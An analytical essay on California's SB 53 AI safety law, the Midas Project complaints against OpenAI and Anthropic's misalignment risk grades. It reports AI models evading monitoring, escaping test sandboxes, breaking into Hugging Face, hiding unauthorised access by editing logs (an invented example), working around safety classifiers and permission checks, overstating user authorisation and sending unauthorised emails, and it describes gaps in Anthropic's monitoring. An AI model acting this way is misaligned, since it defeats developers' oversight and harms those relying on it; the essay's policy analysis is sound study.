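Each large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased models. Another of the ten is risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

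A large frontier developer must also comply with its own published framework, and a complaint alleges that OpenAI breached this duty. Because the state can punish a developer for breaking rules that the developer wrote, a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one. For example, it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to test for deception before every release than a promise to consider appropriate testing.

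The second public document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders took part, and other steps taken under their frameworks. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

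The signed law requires only summaries, which is less than Wiener had agreed to in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis, sets out that month's amendments. They would have required transparency reports to include the results themselves and explain why the evidence "leads to the stated results". That explanation would have helped readers judge the stated significance of a finding, because they could have compared the reasoning with the evidence. Developers would also have had to give their reasons for deploying the model and disclose any limits they had placed on what outside testers could say.

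A developer can comply while publishing little about misaligned behaviour. A transparency report would have to include a result like the Opus 4 blackmail rate, at least in summary, only if the test was part of a catastrophic risk assessment under the company's framework. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices. Developers may also redact information to protect trade secrets, security and public safety if they describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

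### What goes to the state in confidence

The public does not see some of the most relevant information. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries matter because a developer may use a model in-house for months before releasing it. The July version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the signed law keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from California's public records law.

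Business groups still objected to the schedule as unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. But keeping the summaries confidential means that a reader who suspects a system card understates a risk cannot check it against what the developer told the state.

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports through the office's portal, according to the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From January 2027, it must publish an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has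 reviewed.

### When deception becomes an incident

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury; a catastrophic risk materialises; or a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.

Unlike the other reportable incidents, deception by a model can count before anyone is hurt. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens when nobody is running a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

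The definition excludes a model that deceives only its users, because the deception must target the developer. It also excludes a model that openly ignores an instruction, because that involves no deception. The earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview apparently ignored an instruction openly when it shut down every user's evaluations.

The exclusion for evaluations sensibly spares researchers from filing an incident report every time a model lies in a scenario built to see whether it will. Requiring those reports might discourage the research. But the exclusion depends on what the evaluation was "designed to elicit", and many tests measure something else, such as programming or hacking skill. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests of this kind. If a model deceived its developer during a hacking test, the exclusion appears not to apply under the statute's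 wording, though the developer might argue that its testers were looking for any kind of misconduct. The developer usually writes the description of the test's purpose, so it has some influence over whether the exclusion applies.

The requirement that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk has a larger effect. The July version of the bill lacked it, so any deception of this kind outside a designed test would have been reportable. Under the signed law, reporting depends on what the deception implies about a risk of mass casualties or enormous losses, and so on the finding's stated significance. A developer that concludes "this behaviour does not materially increase catastrophic risk" is both interpreting the finding and giving its reason for not reporting it.

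The developer's conclusion does not bind a court. If the behaviour did demonstrate increased risk, it was an incident whatever the company called it, and failing to report it broke the law. But the developer classifies the event first and usually holds the only logs, so its classification stands unless someone else learns what happened.

The report's required contents add to the pressure. A developer must state why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer reporting deception has to argue in writing that its model demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. That would be awkward to reconcile with a system card that called the same risk low. The report is exempt from public records requests, but the office and the Attorney General may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

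The July draft was also stricter about other events. Crossing one of the developer's own risk thresholds for the first time would have counted as an incident in itself, and the developer would have had to report it within 15 days.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights | always an incident | an incident if death or injury results |
| Loss of control of a model | death, injury or property loss | death or injury |
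| Deceiving the developer outside a test designed for it | always an incident | an incident if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First crossing of a risk threshold | an incident | not an incident |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | public | confidential summaries to the state |
| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | banned | banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
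| Independent audits | every year from 2030 | none |

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that an Assembly committee weakened SB 53 on 29 August and that further amendments had weakened it again by 5 September. Wiener's spokesman attributed the changes to discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. According to the committee's September analysis, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The Senate accepted the final text on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to *CA SB53* (2025) on LegiScan, a legislative tracker.

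### The ban on misleading statements

A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make such a statement about its compliance with its own framework. On its face, the ban covers blog posts, interviews and evidence to legislators as well as the documents the law requires.

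The law does not define "materially", but lawyers generally treat a point as material if it would matter to the reader's decision. The ban covers "misleading" as well as "false" statements about catastrophic risk, so it includes statements that are literally true but framed to deceive. A company that plays down how often its model lies to customers would probably not break this rule, although other laws might apply.

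One of the September amendments added an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a sincere executive who never asked the safety team for its results could fail on reasonableness. A company could also fail on good faith if its staff did not believe the argument it made, even if that argument was respectable. The exception protects developers whose honest forecasts turn out to be wrong, and they need that protection if they are to publish forecasts at all.

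The exception applies only to statements, not to the duty to report incidents. A developer that sincerely but wrongly decides a deception was harmless may therefore have a defence for saying so in public, but none for failing to tell the state. However, the final text ties the amount of any penalty to the severity of the violation, which would presumably help such a developer.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million in an earlier version. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it, so a customer, a rival or an injured person cannot enforce the law directly. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company is also subject to the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section sets no fine for it.

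Business groups called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The July draft would have met part of that objection. It distinguished knowing violations from unknowing ones and dangerous violations from harmless ones, and it gave developers 30 days to correct the mildest kind. The signed law has no correction period.

A $1 million fine, however, is a weak deterrent to deliberate understatement. Even a company that barely meets the revenue threshold takes in that much in less than a day. If a frank report would lose the company a large customer, the fine alone is unlikely to change its decision. Several misleading statements could bring several fines, but the law does not specify how to count violations when a company repeats one claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview.

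### Three sentences about one finding

An invented example shows how the rules work together. A large frontier developer uses an unreleased model as a programming assistant for its own staff. In 14 of 200,000 sessions, the model uses a password without permission and edits the activity log to hide this from the staff. Nobody has set up a test to provoke this behaviour. In an internal memo, the safety team calls it deliberate concealment.

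The finding meets most of the definition of an incident, because the model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring and was not in a designed test. The company must report it within 15 days if and only if the episode also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Meanwhile, the company is drafting a public post on safety, and its staff propose three sentences for it.

The first is "We have found no cases of our models evading our monitoring," which the company's own memo shows to be false. The law lists the circumvention of oversight among the risks that a framework must address, so the company would have a weak argument if it claimed that the sentence has nothing to do with catastrophic risk because the sessions involved only routine programming. If the post's author had not seen the memo, the sentence might have been sincere, but it would be hard to call it reasonable when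 asking the safety team would have corrected it.

The second is "In 14 of 200,000 internal sessions, the model altered logs to hide unauthorised access; we judge that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk, because the sessions had no access to model weights or critical systems." This gives the finding, the judgement and a reason that an investigator could check. If the reason is true and the company believes its conclusion, the exception should protect the statement even if other experts would disagree. The statement loses that protection if the sessions did have access to weights or critical systems, or if the safety team had concluded that the risk was serious and the company ignored it. The statement also records the company's decision not to file an incident report, so an error could lead to a penalty for the missing report.

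The third statement is "In rare cases the model produced inaccurate logs during internal use, and our safeguards remained effective." Each half is arguably true, since the logs were inaccurate and something did reveal the 14 cases. But "inaccurate logs" suggests a software fault, and a reader would not guess that the model had hidden its conduct. The sentence also omits that the safeguards are known to have worked only in the cases they caught. The law covers this sentence if the misleading part is material, and the memo would make it hard for the company to claim good faith. Without the memo, or if the safety team had honestly disagreed about whether the model was hiding anything, the company would probably avoid a penalty.

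The first sentence is the easiest to punish once the facts are known, while the third could go unchallenged for years because nothing in it prompts a reader to investigate. Only the second discloses the finding. The example also shows that proving a statement misleading depends on frank internal documents. A company worried about liability has a reason to write fewer of them, which would leave its managers less well informed.

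### Does the ban reward silence?

The developer in the example could also publish nothing. The model is unreleased, so no transparency report is due, and a ban on misleading statements does not punish a company for saying nothing. If the company has assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model, it must send the state a summary, but the public will not see it.

The main objection to the ban on misleading statements is that anything a developer's staff say about catastrophic risk could prompt an investigation, while leaving it out of a podcast or blog post carries no such risk. Cautious lawyers will therefore advise staff to say less. The loss may be greatest for tentative warnings, which are useful to the public but easy to call misleading later. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, quotes a related concern about the bill's compulsory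 reports from one of its opponents, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. It argued that publishing detailed reports would raise legal and reputational risks even for speculative harms.

Supporters can reply that the law requires disclosure rather than relying on voluntary speech. A large frontier developer has to publish a framework, summarise its assessments and their results at each release, send regular summaries to the state and report incidents. Failing to do any of these carries the same maximum penalty as making a false statement. The ban on false or misleading statements keeps developers from filling the required documents with empty assurances. Leaving results out of those documents is also risky, because a summary that reports low risk but omits the main contrary result may be misleading as a whole.

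In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A legal duty to disclose applies whether or not customers notice what is missing, unlike unravelling, in which companies disclose because customers treat silence as a bad sign.

The reply is strong for the required documents but weak for everything else. Developers choose which assessments their frameworks call for, the public sees only summaries, and research on conduct below the catastrophic level remains voluntary. When an internal test produces a strange result, a developer is still safest not publishing a blog post about it. Proposals from 2026 would add a reward for candour.

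The ban's effects on honest and dishonest speech both depend on the size of the fine and the chance of a successful case. If a developer puts that chance at 1 per cent for a careful, well-supported post, the expected fine is at most $10,000, before legal fees and bad publicity. That is unlikely to silence a company that wants to speak. If the chance is 10 per cent for a slanted post, the expected fine is still at most $100,000. By cutting the maximum penalty, the legislature weakened both the objection that the ban chills honest speech and the ban's effect on understatement.

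### Employees as a check on understatement

Because the state receives no raw logs and the final law dropped independent audits, the Attorney General will often depend on someone inside the company to reveal that a statement is misleading. The committee's July analysis had defended audits by comparing developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams.

The whistleblower rules protect two groups of employees differently. Covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of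 legal violations. Because a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk is now a violation, the Institute for Law & AI concludes that any employee who reasonably believes the company has made one can report it to the authorities. An employee who believes the company has failed to report an incident can do the same.

This is the law's most practical check on understatement. In the invented example, the author of the memo could take it to the Attorney General, which makes the third sentence riskier for the company than it looks from outside. If the company retaliates, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update and normally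 inform officers and directors every quarter.

Critics argue that amendments between 2 and 5 September severely weakened these protections. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that earlier drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said that an employee would need a crystal ball to show in advance that a safety problem would cause damage on the required scale. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the compromise, telling the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people could let some of them abuse the rules and expose trade secrets.

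SB 53 protects covered employees who report danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. They need reasonable cause to believe in the danger but do not have to prove that it will come about. Winshell therefore goes too far in describing the law as mostly protecting people only after harm has occurred, although three of the four critical safety incidents do require harm. Rosenberg's criticism about scale is stronger, and the Institute for Law & AI also worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will deter people from reporting. The narrower definition of a covered employee matters less for understatement, because the general law protects all employees who report violations.

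Other criticisms of the law are harder to answer. It does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages. The law's protections also exclude contractors, and since developers often hire outsiders to test their models, this leaves out many of the people best placed to notice a misleading system card. The July version of the bill would have barred developers from using contracts to stop testing firms from taking information to the Attorney General. The signed law would not protect an outside tester in Apollo's position who found that a developer had misdescribed the test results.

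## OpenAI's unpublished risk assessments: the complaint that it broke its own framework

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine the developer for breaking it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that calls itself an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without required safeguards. In September it alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework again by releasing three more models, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, without publishing risk assessments it had promised. OpenAI denies breaking the law.

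### What OpenAI had promised about misaligned models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level in each. For a model at High in cybersecurity, the listed safeguards include protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by OpenAI's own staff. A model that is good at hacking might bypass the sandboxes (sealed environments) and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. OpenAI's staff describe a model's safeguards in a Safeguards Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they are sufficient.

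*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, called this attention to misalignment inside the company much better than the single sentence on alignment in the old one. It still concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the framework generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

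OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model with that rating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that the misalignment safeguards did not appear to be in place.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it checked internal use of the model only after the fact, so its monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report. But it argued that the framework did not require the safeguards for this model. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series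 of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column of safeguards beside it contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and a company could reasonably argue that a safeguard is unnecessary when the risk it addresses cannot arise. But the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims a developer can use to show that a misaligned model is safe, and such claims belong in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI could have written the report and defended the claim there. Instead, it treated the lack of autonomy as a reason it didn't need the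 safeguards.

OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also thin. It acknowledged it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The same system card reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. This makes long-range autonomy harder to dismiss but does not prove it, because the centre's experts were directing the work.

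OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of skill, but for autonomy it accepted a lack of evidence as enough. If OpenAI had also had to rule out long-range autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

The risk from this model may still have been low, and OpenAI said its monitoring pointed to a low propensity for misalignment. But a promise to install safeguards applies whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The safeguards were meant to prevent this kind of event, but it happened during a test, and OpenAI could argue that its promise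 covered only deployment.

### Three releases without risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm in every category except manipulation, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model.

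The September complaint concerns the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for these models had no sections matching the four categories and did not mention the framework's risk tiers, one to three. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra announced that the model was the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

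Forlini describes the new framework as committing OpenAI to assign every model a tier in each category and to take different measures for each tier. The text itself is looser:

- OpenAI uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable".
- It sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, and calls those for loss of control exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.
- It does not attach particular safeguards to any tier.
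- It does not explicitly promise to publish the tier that a model receives.

The missing tier matters little for cyber offence, because the description of Tier 3 matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. Anyone with both documents could work out Astra's tier from its published rating.

The omission is more serious for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. Its self-improvement ratings cover part of the subject, but they do not measure whether a model can escape its developer's control. OpenAI had published relevant findings in Astra's system card, where it reported that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. This happened mostly when testers told the models to do so. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier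 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

The new framework's Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests, including by evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Astra may fall short of that, since OpenAI thought the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the finding raises the question of which tier Astra belongs in, and OpenAI disclosed the behaviour without answering that question in the card.

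OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations. That doesn't explain the missing assessments, since OpenAI itself chose the newer document as its SB 53 framework. A stronger defence would be that the alignment results in the system cards are the promised "details" on loss of control under a different heading. A court would then have to decide whether details of an assessment must include its conclusion. OpenAI would also have to show that the cards met SB 53's separate requirement to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

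The complaint does not establish that OpenAI skipped the assessments, and the company may have done them without publishing the results. That would be better for safety than not doing them, but the public would still lack information that OpenAI had said it would publish.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance on 16 November. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The suit centres on the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, so it does not appear to test either of the Midas Project's complaints directly.

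### How a duty to keep promises can weaken them

It is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's own research, gives an example from before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but the score was clearly above it.

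Google's framework, by contrast, requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. It told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later said it had done more. Gallagher considers this an evasion, but proving a breach would mean arguing over what "meaningful" and "material" mean.

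SB 53 gives this difference legal consequences. The law lists the subjects a developer must cover, but the developer decides how precisely to address each one and can revise the text later. A cautious lawyer would therefore want firm wording only where the company is sure to comply, such as on the date of its annual review. The lawyer would prefer words such as "appropriate" to describe what the company will do if a model deceives its staff, because a firm promise might delay a valuable release.

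Precise reports are less risky for a developer than precise promises, because it can check an account of past events before publishing it, while a promise covers models that do not yet exist. The law could therefore lead a developer to publish more exact test results while committing less firmly to how it will respond to them.

The fine probably explains little of this caution. Even if the state counted all four risk categories separately for each of the three releases, it could recover at most $12 million, and Gallagher gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion. Bad publicity, and the risk that a plaintiff will quote a broken promise in a larger lawsuit, are better reasons for caution.

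### Did OpenAI's promises become vaguer?

The table compares the two frameworks. The older one remains in use, so the newer one has not replaced its commitments.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident |
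| Loss of control | not a category, though related abilities are listed for research | a category with three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Safeguards against a misaligned model | required before large-scale internal use of a model at High in cybersecurity | "appropriate" measures, none tied to a tier |
| Model at the top level | halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | do not deploy while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
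| Publication | results for each tracked category and the reasons for deployment | "details of these assessments" |

The wording about safeguards and publication fits the explanation. In February, OpenAI was accused of breaking its most specific commitment on misalignment, and the framework it named under SB 53 three months later has no equivalent commitment. The newer document does set exact procedures, with an assessment every 12 months and a 30-day limit for publishing material changes, both of which match the law's deadlines. The Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework, while OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the newer document and decides which are necessary. Gallagher reports that Anthropic also wrote a separate, thinner document for SB 53.

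But OpenAI was already loosening some of its commitments in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. That month, Fortune (2025) reported criticism by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. The same revision of its framework dropped persuasion as a risk category. It also included a clause, better explained by competition than by liability, that allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI acknowledged the change, remained more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

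The law may also have made the newer document broader. The document covers loss of control, a danger named in SB 53, and sets a much lower threshold for the harm it considers. It also brings back a version of the persuasion category, now called harmful manipulation. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, so that category probably comes from the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI also wrote the document to satisfy.

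Some of the vagueness may reflect how hard long-range autonomy is to measure. A company without a good test has reason to call its tiers exploratory, since an exact threshold based on a poor one could mislead readers. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. A developer can also limit its own commitments while supporting stricter laws for everyone, and OpenAI has supported some regulation. Institute for Security and Technology researchers describe a proposal OpenAI published in June 2026 for a federal system that would codify SB 53 and similar state laws. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company argued that the rules should go beyond reporting.

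The evidence suggests that SB 53 affected where OpenAI makes its firmest promises more than how firm they are. The detailed commitments remain in the Preparedness Framework, while the framework designated under the law is more general. This makes the detailed commitments harder to enforce through the law's duty to follow a published framework, although a misleading statement about them could still violate SB 53.

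OpenAI's plan for the disputed sentence also supports this explanation. In February it said that future versions of the Preparedness Framework would make the autonomy condition explicit. The requirement would be clearer but would apply to fewer models, and OpenAI would decide whether a model met the condition using tests that it admitted were not robust. Both frameworks predate the September complaint, so OpenAI's next revision will be a better test of the explanation. If the revision removes the loss-of-control tiers or the sentence about publishing details, that would suggest the complaint made OpenAI more cautious about its promises. If OpenAI starts publishing a loss-of-control tier for each model, the law will have produced the disclosure that the Midas Project asked for.

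## How Anthropic grades misalignment risk in its system cards and risk reports

OpenAI left readers to infer how it rated the risk of losing control of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic publishes a grade for a similar risk in its system cards and in risk reports that cover all its models at once. From February to July 2026, the grade was always some form of "very low". In August it rose to "low", and Anthropic kept that grade for its next model in September.

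| Date in 2026 | Model or document | Grade | Comparison or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible | no dangerous coherent goals |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | very low | higher than for earlier models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | very low | summary read "low" until a correction |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | very low | higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
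| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | very low | no new concerning properties |
| 14 August | Risk report on all models | low | more uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | low | no significant increase since August |

Several of these grades depend on earlier ones. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk it had already graded "very low", and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This saves work, but an error in one grade carries over to the grades that depend on it.

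### What the words cover

The grade covers a much narrower danger than misaligned behaviour in general. In the September card, Anthropic describes AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals and hide what they are doing. The risk is that such a system takes misaligned actions that "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and distorting decisions inside major governments. The grade does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

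This bar is far higher than SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. A model could break into a company's servers and cause expensive damage without much affecting the odds of a global catastrophe, so a "very low" grade gives little information about the risk of that kind of harm.

Anthropic's August risk report defines misalignment in terms of the computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's published account of the character it wants Claude to have). The blogger thezvi quotes this definition in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report. Under this definition, a model can be misaligned even if everything it writes looks harmless.

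Anthropic's misalignment risk grades are loosely defined. After working through the report, thezvi did not think there was a strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", and called the conclusion "kind of vibey". Without a strict definition, a grade of "low" is too vague to test.

In June, the executive summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rated alignment risk "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Someone who had read only the summary could not have spotted the mistake, which shows how little a reader can learn from the rating words alone. Seven weeks later, Anthropic adopted "low" as the rating for all its models.

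### The behaviour beside the grade

The Opus 4.6 report argued that the risk was very low, but also described the model as sometimes too eager. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and during internal trials it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to other systems. An earlier version of Mythos Preview, the next model in the table, shut down other users' evaluations.

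The September card has the longest such list. Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched subagents (copies of itself that work on part of a task) with permission checks switched off. During outside testing, it exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated low severity. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Anthropic's monitors found the workarounds in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions they covered.

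Anthropic was not more worried because it judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. Its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious action or long-term deception. If that is right, the behaviour is compatible with a low risk of catastrophe, because the eight pathways mostly require a model that has its own goals or hides its actions for a long time. This inference is weaker for a model that can hide its behaviour well, and Anthropic took two of its own test results as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

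The grade also does not track measured behaviour. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, yet Anthropic graded its risk "low", up from "very low" for Mythos 5 in June, because the company's confidence in its own assessment had changed.

### How eight claims add up to a grade

The August report builds its grade from eight claims. It starts by splitting misalignment into three kinds: known; unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would appear across many situations; and unknown and context-dependent, meaning that only special conditions would bring it out. The risk from each kind is a product, and the total is the sum of the three:

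risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents

Most of the claims are rough estimates of one of these factors. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and, with less confidence, that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. It then argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment, and are somewhat likely to prevent it from pervasive misalignment.

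The formula is true by definition, as thezvi points out, so the result depends on the values used. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that context-dependent misalignment exists, a 1 per cent chance that it would lead to catastrophe if nothing intervened, and a 20 per cent chance that safeguards fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. If the safeguards turn out to fail 60 per cent of the time, the risk rises to about one in 1,700. Readers cannot tell from the words "very low" and "low" whether a threefold increase moves a model from one to the other.

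The July disclosures of break-ins by Claude models bear most directly on the safeguards. Anthropic argues, in part, that a misaligned model would have to reason about its plan so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. Members of Congress replied, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that by the company's own account the earliest incident it had disclosed went undetected for about three months, and that they saw no sign Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. thezvi makes the same objection. Anthropic could answer that the monitoring it relies on covers its staff's use of the models, whereas the break-ins happened in tests. That would weaken the objection, but it would also mean that the monitoring did not cover a setting in which models had real access to the internet.

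Anthropic has also described gaps in its monitoring of staff use. One automated monitor checks a 25 per cent sample of certain potentially risky actions. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. People then review about 50 cases a week. A tester from METR found further weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

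thezvi finds a flaw in the logic as well. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment, which someone introduces on purpose, as "low". If one part of the total is low, he argues, the total cannot be very low. Anthropic uses the claim to justify confining its analysis to misalignment that arises naturally, so "very low" may have been consistent as a grade for that part. It would not have been a grade for the whole risk from misaligned models, which is how most readers would take it.

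### What would change the grade

Anthropic comes closest to stating a condition in its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges in the August report that if this claim is false, many of the other claims fail too, and that it worries about being wrong.

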